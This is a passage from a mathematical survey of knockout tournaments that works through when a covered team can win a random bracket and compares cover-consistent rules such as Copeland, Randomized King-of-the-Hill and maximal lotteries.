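- It must put 4 in the same half as 1 and 2. Two of the six remaining slots are in that half, so the probability is 1/3.
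- It must put 3 in the other half, which contains four of the five remaining slots. The probability is 4/5. In the fifth slot, 3 would beat 4 in the first round and then lose to 1.

Teams 5 to 8 can't stop any of the top four, so nothing else matters. The probability that team 3 wins is

$$\frac17\times\frac13\times\frac45=\frac{4}{105}\approx 3.8\%.$$

The same number gives the other teams' chances. If teams 5 to 8 are ignored, the top four play one of 15 small brackets. Three are balanced, with two semi-finals and a final. In the other twelve, which are lopsided, two teams meet, the winner meets a third, and the winner of that match meets the fourth. Team 3 wins only the lopsided bracket in which 1 meets 2, the winner meets 4, and the winner of that match meets 3. The draw treats all teams alike, so each lopsided bracket has probability 4/105. That leaves 57/105 for the three balanced brackets,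 or 19/105 each.

Team 1 wins two of the balanced brackets and five of the lopsided ones. Team 2 wins one balanced and three lopsided, team 3 wins one lopsided, and team 4 wins three lopsided. The probabilities are therefore

$$r_1=\frac{2\cdot19+5\cdot4}{105}=\frac{58}{105},\quad r_2=\frac{19+3\cdot4}{105}=\frac{31}{105},\quad r_3=\frac{4}{105},\quad r_4=\frac{3\cdot4}{105}=\frac{12}{105}.$$

Two of these probabilities match published formulas. Pennock and colleagues call the pattern among the top four teams a superman–kryptonite tournament. Team 1 (the superman) beats everyone except team 4 (the kryptonite), and team 4 beats nobody else in the group. They give general formulas for these two teams' chances of winning when weaker teams join the field. With eight slots, the formulas give 58/105 for team 1 and 12/105 for team 4.

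Team 3 is the only covered team among the four and the least likely to win. Team 4 is three times as likely to win, although Team 3 beats it and both have five wins in the full record.

### Weak teams change the odds at the top

If the top four play alone, only the three balanced brackets are possible. Team 1 then wins with probability 2/3 and team 2 with probability 1/3, while teams 3 and 4 can't win. The added teams lose to all four and don't change the results among them, but with these teams in the draw, team 3 or 4 wins in 16 of every 105 draws, or about 15%.

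Dominant sub-tournament consistency rules this out, since it requires each top-group team's chance of winning to stay the same when weaker teams join. The random bracket violates it for all four teams. Team 1's chance drops from 70/105 to 58/105 and team 2's from 35/105 to 31/105, while team 3's rises from zero to 4/105 and team 4's from zero to 12/105.

One extra team causes the whole change. A field of five needs eight slots, and the top four advance past the three byes just as they would beat teams 6, 7 and 8. The top four therefore have the same chances in any field of five to eight teams. A ninth team causes the next change by doubling the bracket to 16 slots.

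For 16 slots, group the other slots by the round in which their occupants could meet team 1. One slot holds its first-round opponent, two slots lead to the second round, four to the third and eight to the fourth. Team 3 wins if 2, 4 and 3 are in three different groups, in that order of rounds. The number of ways to place them is

$$1\cdot2\cdot4+1\cdot2\cdot8+1\cdot4\cdot8+2\cdot4\cdot8=120,$$

out of $15\cdot14\cdot13=2{,}730$, which gives 4/91. With N slots, the same sum gives

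$$r_3=\frac{N-4}{21(N-3)},$$

which is zero for N = 4 and approaches 1/21 as N grows. This is also the probability of each of the other lopsided brackets, so it determines all four teams' chances.

| Team | 4 teams | 5 to 8 teams | 9 to 16 teams | Limit for large fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/3 (66.7%) | 58/105 (55.2%) | 146/273 (53.5%) | 11/21 (52.4%) |
| 2 | 1/3 (33.3%) | 31/105 (29.5%) | 79/273 (28.9%) | 2/7 (28.6%) |
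| 3 | 0 | 4/105 (3.8%) | 4/91 (4.4%) | 1/21 (4.8%) |
| 4 | 0 | 4/35 (11.4%) | 12/91 (13.2%) | 1/7 (14.3%) |

Adding the fifth team causes most of the change, and a million more teams would raise team 3's chance by only about one percentage point. Pennock and colleagues proved that in a superman–kryptonite group of n teams, where n is a power of two, the kryptonite's chance never exceeds $1/(2^{n-1}-1)$, however many weaker teams join. For n = 4 this bound is 1/7, which equals the limit for team 4.

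### Limits on a covered team's chance

In this example the covering team is far more likely to win than the team it covers, by 31 to 4. Chen and Hwang (1988) proved in *Stronger players win more balanced knockout tournaments* that a stronger player is always at least as likely as a weaker one to win a balanced, randomly drawn knockout. They call one player stronger than another if the first is more likely to win when the two meet and has at least as good a chance against every third player. When results are certain, a covering team is stronger in this sense than the team it covers, so a balanced random bracket can never give the covered team the better chance. The bracket must be balanced, because Israel had shown in 1982 that a weaker player can be more likely to win an unbalanced knockout.

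No single covered team can win more than half the time, since the team that covers it wins at least as often. With eight slots, all covered teams together also win at most half the time. Suppose i covers j and j wins the bracket. By the earlier three-round argument, i must have lost its first match to some team k. If i and j swap places in the draw, k still wins that first match, because every team that beats i also beats j. Team i, in j's old place, beats everyone j beat and becomes champion.

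In an eight-slot bracket, only the team three wins away from the champion can cover it. After the swap, the team in that position is j, which lost to i in the full record, so the new champion is uncovered. A second swap restores the original draw, so no two draws with covered champions lead to the same new draw. At least as many draws therefore have uncovered champions as covered ones, and an eight-slot random bracket crowns a covered team at most half the time.

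With more slots, i may win several matches before it loses, and putting j in its place can change who advances, so the swap no longer works. The probability that some covered team wins has no upper bound below 1.

Having many covered teams doesn't by itself make a covered champion likely. With 128 teams, Moulin's single-upset example, a superman–kryptonite tournament, leaves only teams 1, 2 and 128 uncovered. Team 128 can beat only team 1, so it can do so only if they meet in the first round. They do with probability 1/127, and team 2 then wins the title. Otherwise team 1 wins. A covered team can therefore never win the random bracket here, but adding one more team that lost to everyone would create 127 byes and make a covered winner possible.

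### Three blocks with captains

A covered champion is likely only if the uncovered teams are few and easy to eliminate. The construction divides the field into three blocks, X, Y and Z, as equal in size as possible. Every team in X beats all of Y, every team in Y beats all of Z, and every team in Z beats all of X. Each block has a captain that beats the rest of its block. The remaining results can go either way.

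The captain of X covers every other team in X, because it beats all of them and, like them, beats all of Y. Only teams in Z beat this captain, and none of them covers it, because they lose to the teams in Y, which the captain beats. The same is true of the other two blocks, so the three captains are the only uncovered teams, however large the field is.

Even with eight teams, this design produces a covered champion six times as often as the earlier example. Let X and Y have three teams each and Z two. The captain of X wins if none of its three opponents comes from Z. There are 210 ways to assign the other seven slots to blocks. If its first opponent is from X, it wins in 44 of the 60 possible assignments. If its first opponent is from Y, it wins in 30 of 90. Its chance is therefore 74/210. The same method gives the captain of Y 28/210 and the captain of Z 40/140. Together the captains win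 with probability 27/35, which leaves 8/35, or about 22.9%, for covered teams.

For large fields, the draw is easier to picture one round at a time. *Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* (2021) defines the random bracket by pairing the survivors at random before every round, which gives each team the same chance of winning as a single random draw at the start would.

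Suppose that at some stage a share p of the surviving teams comes from X and a share q from Y. A match produces a winner from X if both teams are from X, or if one is from X and the other from Y. In a large field, the share of X in the next round is therefore close to

$$p^2+2pq=p(p+2q).$$

With p = q = 1/3, this is again 1/3, and the same holds for Y and Z. Fischer, Procaccia and Samorodnitsky give the equation in *A New Perspective on Implementation by Voting Trees* and point out that it holds whatever the results inside the blocks.

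A captain loses only to teams from one other block, and about a third of its possible opponents in each early round come from that block. It therefore survives each of these rounds with probability close to 2/3, and L of them with probability close to $(2/3)^L$.

This can be made exact for any fixed L. A captain's first L matches depend only on the $2^L-1$ other teams in its section of the bracket. As the field grows, these become a tiny sample of it, and their blocks behave more and more like independent draws with probability 1/3 each. The captain's chance of surviving L rounds then tends to exactly $(2/3)^L$. An uncovered champion must be one of the three captains, so in the limit its probability is at most

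$$3\left(\frac23\right)^L.$$

This is about 5.2% for L = 10 and 0.09% for L = 20. L can be as large as we like, so the probability of a covered champion can be made arbitrarily close to 1.

The argument uses only the early rounds because the equal shares don't last. In the equation, a slight imbalance between blocks grows by about 15% per round as the lead passes from one block to another. Fischer and colleagues proved that when one block's share is very small, the blocks take turns almost dominating the field. By then the captains have probably lost, and it doesn't matter which block the champion comes from.

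This result is compatible with Chen and Hwang's theorem, because each captain is still at least as likely to win as any other team in its block. But each block has many other teams, and their small chances of winning add up to nearly all of the probability.

### Covered champions and weak champions

A covered champion in the three-block tournament beats every team in another block, a third of the field, so it is not especially weak. If the non-captains have about equal records within their blocks, each beats about half the field, while a captain beats about two thirds. The champion then has roughly three quarters as many wins as the best team.

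Fischer and colleagues used a similar design to study numbers of wins. They considered voting trees, which are knockouts in which a team may occupy several slots. Their design has three equal blocks in a cycle, and one block contains a team that beats the rest of its block. They showed that in large fields no fixed voting tree can guarantee a winner with more than about 3/4 of the highest number of wins. If the tree is chosen at random, the guarantee for the winner's average number of wins is at most about 5/6 of the highest number.

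The random bracket does much worse by this measure. Hulett (2019), in *Single-Elimination Brackets Fail to Approximate Copeland Winner*, used three blocks of very unequal size: a few strong teams, a few weak ones and a large mediocre majority. The strong beat the mediocre, the mediocre beat the weak, and the weak beat the strong. With suitable sizes, the strong teams eliminate nearly all the mediocre ones and then lose to the weak teams, so a weak team almost always wins the title even though it would lose to most of the field. Hulett proved that, in the worst case, the ratio of the champion's average number of wins to the highest number of wins approaches zero as the field grows. Picking a team at random would achieve a ratio of about half.

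Hulett's weak champions need not be covered. Teams within a block have records as nearly equal as possible, so if the weak block has an odd number of teams, they all have the same number of wins and none covers another. No mediocre team covers a weak one, because weak teams beat the strong teams and mediocre teams don't. No strong team does either, because it loses to every weak team. A rule that satisfied cover consistency could therefore crown one of these weak teams. By contrast, the three-block tournament with captains has covered champions that beat about half the field.

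## Chosen seedings, random tournaments and recorded results

A team has some chance of winning the random bracket exactly when at least one draw makes it champion. An organiser who wants to rig a knockout has to find such a draw, so theorems about rigging also show when a covered team can win the random bracket. Most of these theorems assume a full bracket, in which the number of teams n is a power of two.

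### Teams that can win under some draw

A king that beats at least half the field wins under some draw. Vassilevska Williams proved this in 2010, and *Who Can Win a Single-Elimination Tournament?* (Kim, Suksompong and Vassilevska Williams, 2018) generalises it.

Let K be such a king, A the set of teams it beats and B the set of teams that beat it, so A is larger than B. The organiser first pairs as many teams in B as possible with teams in A that beat them. K then plays one of the unpaired teams in A. The other unpaired teams play within their own sets, apart from at most one mixed match. K advances and is still a king among the survivors, because any surviving team b from B loses to some team a in A that also survives. If a had been left unpaired, the organiser could have paired it with b, so a was paired and won its match. Counting the survivors shows that K still beats at least half of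 them, so the organiser can do the same in every round until K is champion.

Any team with the most wins meets this condition. It is a king by Landau's theorem, and it has at least $n/2$ wins because the average is $(n-1)/2$. Kim and colleagues show that the team that would win most often if the winner of each match stayed on to face a random challenger also meets the condition.

The threshold of one half can't be lowered. *Fixing Knockout Tournaments With Seeds* (Manurangsi and Suksompong, 2022) describes a king K that beats $n/2-1$ teams and loses to the other $n/2$, which form the set B. Only one of the teams K beats, y, beats anyone in B. Team y can eliminate only one member of B per round, and the others lose only to each other. B therefore keeps at least half the places in every round, including the final, so K can't win under any draw.

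Kim and colleagues also give a condition under which a covered team can win. Let C be the set of teams that cover K, let A again be the teams K beats, and let B be the remaining teams, which beat K but lose to someone in A. Some draw makes K champion if all of the following hold:

- K beats at least half the field.
- Every team in A beats every team in B.
- Every team in C loses to some team in B.
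- B is at least as large as C.

The organiser uses B to eliminate C, and A to eliminate B.

In the smallest case, K beats five teams, all five beat b, b beats c, and c beats K and the five, so c covers K. K wins if b meets c in the first round and K is in the other half of the draw. This happens with probability 1/7 × 2/3 = 2/21, or about 9.5%, which is two and a half times team 3's chance in the earlier eight-team example.

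Suksompong reports in *Tournaments in Computational Social Choice* that a covered team may be unable to win under any draw, even if it beats all but two of its opponents and can reach every other team in at most three wins. Suppose, in the example above, that a is the only team K beats that can beat b, and that a loses to everyone else. Now c loses only to b, and b loses only to a. Team a can survive the first round only by beating b there, but then b can't eliminate c. K therefore can't win, however many other teams it beats.

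### Possible champions and uncovered teams

The set of teams that can win under some draw may overlap very little with the set of uncovered teams. Kim and colleagues proved that for any positive proportion r, however small, there is a tournament in which the proportion of uncovered teams that can win and the proportion of possible winners that are uncovered are both below r.

A 128-team example of their construction has a small block S of 11 teams, a large block L of 115 teams, and two single teams, x and y. Team x beats y and all of L. Team y beats all of S and L. Every team in L beats every team in S, and every team in S beats x. Within each block, the teams stand in a circle, and each beats the next five teams in S or the next 57 in L.

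Team y covers every team in L. The other 13 teams are uncovered. For example, each team in S beats x, which beats y and all of L, and it beats every other team in S either directly or through one team in between. But a team in S has only six wins in the full record, and winning a 128-team bracket takes seven. So x and y are the only uncovered teams that can win.

Every team in L can win. If x eliminates y in the first round and a team from S then eliminates x, no remaining team outside L can beat a team in L, so the champion comes from L. All the teams in L have equivalent records, so each of them wins under some draw. Altogether, 115 of the 117 possible champions are covered.

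In a random draw, though, a covered team wins with a probability of only about one in 18,000. It wins only if x beats y and later loses to a team from S, and teams from S rarely survive the first round because most of their possible opponents are in L. In the earlier three-block construction, by contrast, a covered champion becomes almost certain as the field grows.

### Finding a draw

According to Suksompong's survey, Aziz and colleagues proved that deciding whether a particular team can win under some draw is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. The problem remains NP-complete even if the team is a king that beats a quarter of the field. The fastest method in the survey takes a number of steps that roughly doubles with each added team. This method also counts the winning draws, which gives the team's exact chance of winning a random bracket.

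Official seeds restrict the organiser's choice. Manurangsi and Suksompong give the example of 32-player ATP tennis events, where eight players are seeded. The top two can't meet before the final, the top four can't meet before the semi-finals, and no two of the eight can meet before the quarter-finals.

Under such rules, a king that beats every opponent but one may be unable to win. Suppose the king K loses only to z, and z loses only to y. If y and z are the top two seeds, they can't meet before the final, so z always reaches it, and K would lose to z there or earlier.

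Seeds can also prevent a covered team from winning. In the eight-team example from Pennock and colleagues, suppose teams 1 to 4 are the top four seeds. They all win their first matches and then play a balanced four-team bracket, which a covered team can never win. This depends on the right seeds, which an organiser has to choose without knowing the full record.

### Tournaments decided by coin tosses

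The examples so far were built to make the bracket fail. Random models show what happens in more typical tournaments. In the simplest model, each match is a fair coin flip, so all tournaments on n teams are equally likely.

In this model, large tournaments almost never have a covered team. Fey proved this in 2008, as Scott and Fey (2010), in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, report. Suksompong (2024) gives a short proof in a tutorial that shares its main title with the survey. For x to cover y, x must beat y, and no third team may both lose to y and beat x. Each third team does both with probability 1/4, so x covers y with probability $\frac12\left(\frac34\right)^{n-2}$. There are $n(n-1)$ ordered pairs of teams, so the expected number of pairs in which one team covers the other is

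$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\left(\frac34\right)^{n-2}.$$

This expected number approaches zero as n grows, because the exponential factor shrinks much faster than the number of pairs increases. The probability that at least one team is covered is at most this expected number, so it approaches zero too.

For eight teams, the chance of a covered champion can be calculated exactly. Label a finished bracket as in the example from Schvartzman and colleagues: A is the champion and beat B, C and E, while C beat D, E beat F and G, and G beat H. Only H can cover A. For this to happen, three things must be true of the matches that nobody played:

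- H must beat A, B, C and E, which has probability 1/16.
- G must beat A, because H lost to G. This has probability 1/2.
- For each of D and F, either that team beats A or H beats that team. This has probability 3/4 for each.

The product is 9/512, or about 1.8%. In larger brackets, adding up each team's probability of covering the champion gives an upper limit on the probability that the champion is covered.

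| Teams | Expected number of covering pairs | Chance that a random bracket crowns a covered team |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.0 | 1.8% |
| 16 | 2.1 | at most 0.63% |
| 32 | 0.09 | at most 0.014% |
| 64 | 0.00004 | less than one in 30 million |

Manurangsi and Suksompong's paper on generalized kings quotes the mathematician Stephen Maurer, who found the number of kings surprising. Maurer recalls a student whose program counted the kings in 100 random flocks of 16 chickens. No flock had fewer than eight kings, and most had 14, 15 or 16.

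So in large coin-toss tournaments the random bracket almost always satisfies cover consistency, but only because the criterion almost never excludes a team. Any other rule would almost always satisfy it too, even choosing the winner at random. Scott and Fey proved that the minimal covering set, a subset of the uncovered set, also contains every team in almost all large tournaments. The bipartisan set is stricter still and keeps about half the teams. It is defined by a game in which two players each name a team, and the player whose team beats the other's wins. The set consists of the teams that an optimal player sometimes names.

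### Tournaments with an order of strength

Coin tosses are a poor model of sport because favourites usually win. The Condorcet random model ranks the teams by strength, and the weaker team in each match wins with the same probability p, independently of the other matches. The coin-toss model is the case p = 1/2.

The weakest team wins about pn matches in the full record, and it needs $\log_2 n$ of them to win a bracket. So p must be at least of order $\log n/n$ or the team has no realistic chance under any draw. Kim and colleagues proved that this order is also sufficient. If p is at least $64\ln n/n$, then with probability approaching 1 as n grows, every team can win under some draw.

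To make the weakest team w champion in their method, the organiser divides the field into a stronger and a weaker half. Team w probably beats some team v in the top sixth of the field. In the stronger half, v is very likely a king that beats at least half of the other teams, so some draw lets v win that half. The organiser then swaps some other strong teams that w beats into the weaker half. These teams can eliminate the teams that would beat w, so w wins the weaker half and then beats v in the final.

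For every team to be uncovered, the upset rate must be much higher. Saile and Suksompong (2018), in *Robust Bounds on Choosing from Large Tournaments*, proved that the threshold is of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. To reach the strongest team in two wins, the weakest must beat some team that beats the strongest. Both wins are upsets, so if each upset has probability $p$, a given intermediate team provides this path with probability $p^2$, and the expected number of such teams is about $p^2n$. For every team to reach every other one reliably, this number must be of order $\log n$.

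Covered teams can win when p lies between the two thresholds, well above $\log n/n$ but well below $1/\sqrt n$. In this range $p^2n$ is close to zero, so the strongest team almost certainly covers the weakest, yet there is almost certainly a draw that makes the weakest team champion. A random bracket therefore violates cover consistency in almost every large tournament in this range, although such a draw may be extremely rare.

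These thresholds apply to very large fields. With the constant 64 from the proof by Kim and colleagues, the required p exceeds 1/2 in any field of fewer than about 870 teams, so the theorem doesn't apply to a tennis draw. Simulations give a better idea of what happens in fields of ordinary size.

In their paper on generalized kings, Manurangsi and Suksompong generated 10,000 tournaments for each combination of field size and upset probability p. With 100 teams, an average of about 10% were kings at p = 0.02, 80% at p = 0.1 and 90% at p = 0.14, so about a fifth of the field was covered even when one match in ten was an upset. They also proved that once p is at least $50\ln n/n$, at least 90% of the teams are kings with probability approaching 1. Covered teams are thus a minority in most of the range between the thresholds.

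The share of kings also depends on how upsets are distributed. The same paper tests a "gap model", in which teams of similar strength have nearly even matches and the weaker team's chance of winning falls to p only when the weakest team plays the strongest. In fields of more than 60 teams, almost every team was a king. These simulations counted kings, and therefore covered teams, but did not play out brackets, so they do not show how often a covered team would win.

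Saile and Suksompong point out that using the same p for every match is unrealistic. A very strong team should beat a very weak one more reliably than a fairly strong team beats a fairly weak one, and some weak "bogey teams" regularly beat particular stronger opponents. Their model lets each match have a different probability between p and 1 − p and doesn't assume any order of strength. In that model, a p of order $\sqrt{\log n/n}$ is still enough for every team to be a king with high probability, and Manurangsi and Suksompong showed that a p of order $\log n/n$ is still enough for every team to win under some draw. They later proved that this second result also holds with official seeds.

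All these models still assume that matches are independent. Elections fit that assumption poorly because each ballot affects many comparisons at once. According to Saile and Suksompong, Brandt and Seedig (2016) tested eleven ways of selecting the best alternatives, using real data and several models of how voters form rankings. Most methods excluded far more alternatives than the coin-toss theorems suggest. The finding that nearly every alternative is uncovered may therefore not hold for real electorates.

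### Tennis and football

*Empirical Evaluation of Real World Tournaments*, by Mattei and Walsh (2016), comes closest to measuring covered champions. They used the lifetime head-to-head records of leading male tennis players up to 1 February 2014. A player counted as beating another if he had won at least half their matches, and ties and missing pairings went to the higher-ranked player. Rafael Nadal was a Condorcet winner under this rule, so they removed him and studied the other 16 players.

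A 16-player field has 638,512,875 distinct brackets. Mattei and Walsh counted how many of these each player would win, and a player's share of the total is also their chance of winning a random bracket.

| Player | Brackets won | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Roger Federer | 320,366,970 | 50.17% |
| Novak Djokovic | 175,188,825 | 27.44% |
| Andy Murray | 141,180,205 | 22.11% |
| Milos Raonic | 1,203,771 | 0.19% |
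| David Ferrer | 302,736 | 0.05% |
| The other 11 players together | 270,368 | 0.04% |

John Isner could win only 25 of the brackets, and three players could win none. One of those three, Tommy Haas, was ranked twelfth in the world.

Mattei and Walsh were studying how easily an organiser could rig a draw, and they did not report what share of the brackets covered players won, but their counts put an upper limit on it. By Chen and Hwang's theorem, a covering player wins at least as many brackets as the player he covers. Federer won more brackets than anyone else, so he was uncovered, and covered players won at most 49.8%. Their share was at most 0.28% unless Djokovic or Murray was covered.

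The same study used 12 seasons of league football, six each from England and Germany, with 16 teams in each data set. The team that scored more goals over the two meetings counted as the winner, and away goals broke ties. In all 13 data sets, a computer quickly found a winning draw for any team or proved that none existed. It never explored more than 433 choices to find the first winning draw, so the NP-completeness result was no obstacle at this size.

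None of the data sets fitted the coin-toss model. The weaker side's average chance of winning a match was between 33% and 41% in football, estimated from shares of goals, and 30% in tennis, estimated from head-to-head records. In the Condorcet random model with 16 teams and p = 0.3, the strongest team covers the weakest with probability $0.7\times0.91^{14}$, or about 19%, compared with under 1% for coin tosses. Covering is therefore probably fairly common in real fields of this size, even though it disappears in large coin-toss tournaments.

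### Committee experiments

In *The Constrained Instability of Majority Rule*, political scientists Bianco, Lynch and colleagues compare the uncovered set with the decisions of real groups. The experiments used five-player groups on computers and 35-player groups on paper. The researchers estimated the uncovered set for each combination of preferences, and the outcomes were overwhelmingly in or near it. When preferences changed, the outcomes moved with the uncovered set. They did not settle on one point, however, because a majority could still prefer some alternative to whatever the group had chosen.

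These results suggest that groups choosing by majority rule tend to avoid badly covered alternatives. They don't show how often the winner is covered, because an outcome near the uncovered set but outside it is still covered. They also don't come from knockouts, in which a fixed draw determines which alternatives meet and a loser can't return.

### Why the results of a knockout are not enough

No one seems to have published a measurement of how often real knockout champions are covered. The main difficulty is that most pairs of teams never meet in a knockout. Leagues produce a complete record, but they don't choose their champion by knockout. Lifetime records like those in the tennis study supply some of the missing results, but they combine matches from different years, and some pairs have never met. Mattei and Walsh call their assumptions for completing the record unrealistic.

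As with the labelled eight-team bracket earlier, the matches played in a larger full draw are never enough to determine whether the champion is covered. Settling it may take many extra matches. In a 128-player draw, the champion could play the 99 players who might still cover it. Any who won would then have to face the players the champion had beaten, until they lost to one of them or had beaten them all. Finding all the uncovered players is harder still. Suksompong's survey cites a proof by Dey that, in the worst case, the number of results needed grows in proportion to $n^2$, as does the number of matches in a complete round-robin.

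## Rules that never crown a covered team

The Copeland rule never crowns a covered team. It gives the title to a team with the most wins, with ties settled here by lot. Among teams 1 to 4 in the example by Pennock and colleagues, 1 beats 2 and 3, 2 beats 3 and 4, 3 beats 4, and 4 beats 1. Team 2 covers team 3. If only these four play, the Copeland rule picks the champion by lot from 1 and 2, which have two wins each.

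The drawback is the number of matches. Dey (2016), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, proved that finding all the teams with the most wins can take all $n(n-1)/2$ matches. This happens when every team is on course to finish with the same number of wins, because an unexpected result in the last match could still drop one of its two teams out of the tie.

### Randomized King-of-the-Hill

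Schvartzman and colleagues designed a rule that gives the same guarantee, usually without playing every match. They call it Randomized King-of-the-Hill, and it works as follows:

1. If one of the remaining teams beats all the others, it wins the title.
2. Otherwise, pick a remaining team at random (the "prince"), and remove it along with every remaining team it beats.
3. Return to step 1 with the teams that are left.

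In the four-team example nobody is undefeated, so the rule starts by picking a prince. Each team has a 1/4 chance of being picked.

| First prince | Also removed | Teams left | Champion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 and 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 and 3 | 2 |

Team 1 therefore wins with probability 1/2, teams 2 and 4 each win with probability 1/4, and team 3 never wins. The probabilities are the same with all eight teams, because a prince from teams 5 to 8 beats none of the top four.

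To show that the rule is cover consistent, suppose i covers j. If i is the prince, it removes j, because i beats j. If some other prince k removes i, then k beats i, and every team that beats i also beats j, so k removes j too. Team j therefore never outlasts i, and it can't win while i remains because it isn't undefeated.

In a bracket, team i can be eliminated while team j, which it covers, stays in. In the draw that made team 3 champion, team 1 knocked out team 2 but lost to team 4 before it could meet team 3. If team 1 is instead the prince, it plays teams 2 and 3 in the same round and eliminates both.

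*Approximately Strategyproof Tournament Rules in the Probabilistic Setting* describes both rules as versions of one procedure: play some matches, remove the losers, and repeat with the survivors. A bracket pairs off the whole field in each round, so a team that could beat both i and j can eliminate only one of them before it has to face someone else. In Randomized King-of-the-Hill, one team plays all the others. The difference is greatest in the three-block tournament described earlier, where a bracket almost always crowns a covered team if the field is large, while Randomized King-of-the-Hill always crowns one of the three captains.

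The rule is also monotone. Step 1 only saves time, since no prince can remove an undefeated team, which would win once it became prince. We can therefore leave step 1 out and fix the order in which teams become prince, skipping any that have already been removed. Suppose u can beat v but loses on purpose. Their match matters only if one of them becomes prince while the other is still in the field. u is then removed, either as a prince that failed to beat every remaining team or as a team that lost to the prince v. Losing therefore can't help u in any order.

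### The Banks set

In some tournaments, some uncovered teams can't win under Randomized King-of-the-Hill. The teams that can win form the Banks set, which Jeffrey Banks introduced in a 1985 article on agenda control and strategic voting.

Call a group of teams a chain if they can be ranked so that each team beats all those below it. A team belongs to the Banks set if it heads some chain that no single team beats in full. In the four-team example:

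- Team 1 heads the chain 1, 2, 3. The only outsider, team 4, loses to 2.
- Team 2 heads the chain 2, 3, 4. The only outsider, team 1, loses to 4.
- Team 4 heads the chain 4, 1. Both outsiders lose to 1.
- Team 3 heads only the chain 3, 4 and the chain consisting of itself. Team 2 beats both 3 and 4.

The Banks set is therefore {1, 2, 4}, which here is also the uncovered set. A covered team is never in the Banks set, because the team that covers it beats it and every team below it in any chain.

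With seven teams, an uncovered team can fail to be a Banks winner. Let v beat a, b and c, and lose to x, y and z. Among the first three, a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a. Team x beats a and b but loses to c, y beats b and c but loses to a, and z beats c and a but loses to b. Team v is uncovered because every team that beats it loses to a team it beats. But a chain headed by v can include at most two of a, b and c, since those three form a cycle, and one of x, y and z beats every team in that chain and can be added at the top.

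The same obstacle arises in Randomized King-of-the-Hill. Team v can win only if a, b and c remove x, y and z. If a is the first prince, it removes y, but it also removes b, the only team that could have removed z. By symmetry, starting with b or c fails in the same way.

Schvartzman and colleagues proved that the rule can crown a team exactly when the team is in the Banks set. Suppose first that v heads a chain that no team beats in full. The rule may pick the other members of the chain as princes, from the bottom up. Each is still available when its turn comes, because it beats all the earlier princes. Any team that beats v must lose to another member of the chain, so one of these princes removes it, which leaves v undefeated. The rule can't stop early with a different champion, since that team would have to beat v, every earlier prince and every prince still to come, which is the whole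 chain. With finitely many teams, this sequence of picks has a positive probability.

Conversely, suppose v wins after some sequence of princes. Each prince beat all the earlier ones, or it would already have been eliminated, and v beat every prince, so v and the princes form a chain headed by v. No team beats the whole chain, because such a team would have survived every round and would also beat v, so v couldn't have won. Therefore v is in the Banks set.

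A single run of the rule quickly produces a member of the Banks set, the teams that can win under it. But Schvartzman and colleagues cite Gerhard Woeginger's proof that deciding whether a given team is in that set is NP-complete.

### Maximal lotteries

Maximal lotteries avoid covered teams in a different way. They come from the team-naming game that defines the bipartisan set. If both players name the same team, the game is a draw.

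In the four-team example, always naming the same team is a mistake, because every team loses to some other team. The best strategy is to name 1, 2 or 4 with probability 1/3 each. Those three form a cycle, so each wins and loses equally often against this strategy. Team 3 beats 4 but loses to 1 and 2, so it loses more often than it wins. A maximal lottery draws the champion with these same probabilities, so team 3 never wins the tournament.

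In general, the probabilities $p_j$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{j\text{ beats }i}p_j\;\ge\sum_{j\text{ loses to }i}p_j\qquad\text{for every team }i.$$

So for any team i, the champion is at least as likely to be a team that beats i as one that loses to i. The French mathematician Germain Kreweras proposed such lotteries in the 1960s, and researchers in several fields have since rediscovered them.

Every tournament has exactly one maximal lottery. Brandt and Grundbacher (2023), in *The Banks Set and the Bipartisan Set May Be Disjoint*, credit this result to two independent groups in the 1990s. Schvartzman and colleagues, who call the rule the SLP rule, prove it as follows. If there were two different maximal lotteries, every team used by either would break even against both. Let m be the number of these teams, and record their results against each other in a table with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss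 and 0 on the diagonal. If m is even, the determinant of the table is the square of a sum of $(m-1)(m-3)\cdots3\cdot1$ terms, each equal to 1 or −1. This is an odd number of terms, so they can't add up to zero. The determinant is therefore nonzero, and no lottery makes all m teams break even. If m is odd, at most one lottery makes them all break even, so there can't be two.

A covered team never wins. Suppose instead that i covers j and the lottery gives j a positive probability. Any team with positive probability must break even against the lottery, so j does. Team i does at least as well as j against any third team. It also beats j, while j could only draw against itself, and it draws against itself, while j would lose to i. Team i therefore wins more often than it loses against the lottery, which contradicts the inequality above.

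Maximal lotteries and Randomized King-of-the-Hill can give very different odds even when the same teams can win under both. In the 100-team version of Moulin's example, the only upset is team 100's win over team 1. Under Randomized King-of-the-Hill, team 1 wins unless the first prince is 1 or 100, so it has a 98% chance, and teams 2 and 100 have 1% each. The maximal lottery gives each of these three teams a 1/3 chance, although team 1 has 98 wins and team 100 has one.

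Two of these rules can also have no possible winners in common. Brandt and Grundbacher constructed a 36-team tournament in which the bipartisan set has 9 teams and the Banks set is the other 27. The nine form three cycles of three, arranged in a larger cycle. Each beats four of the other eight and loses to four, so the maximal lottery gives each a 1/9 chance. The group contains 27 chains of four teams and none longer. For each of these chains, a different outside team beats all four members. Brandt and Grundbacher arranged the other results so that adding outside teams lower down a chain doesn't get any of the nine into the Banks set.

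The nine teams have 19 wins and 16 losses each, and the other 27 have 17 wins and 18 losses. In this tournament, Randomized King-of-the-Hill can only crown a team with a losing record, while the maximal lottery can only crown one of the nine. Both rules are cover consistent, so two rules can meet the criterion and still have no possible winner in common.

### Gaining by losing under a maximal lottery

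Maximal lotteries are not monotone. Schvartzman and colleagues give an example in which a team raises its chance of winning from 1/5 to 1/3 by deliberately losing a match. A six-team tournament with the same probabilities shows how this can happen.

In a circle of five teams, A to E, each team beats the next two. A sixth team, F, beats B and D but loses to A, C and E. The maximal lottery gives each of A to E a 1/5 chance of winning. It gives F no chance, because F beats only two of the five.

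Suppose A now loses to F on purpose. D, E and F then all beat A, C beats all three of them, and A still beats C. The lottery treats D, E and F as one block in a three-way cycle with A and C, so A, C and the block get 1/3 each. Within the block, D beats E, E beats F and F beats D, so they get 1/9 each. B gets nothing, because it beats C and D but loses to A, E and F. A's loss to F has cut B's chance of winning to zero and lowered the chances of D and E, the two teams that already beat A.

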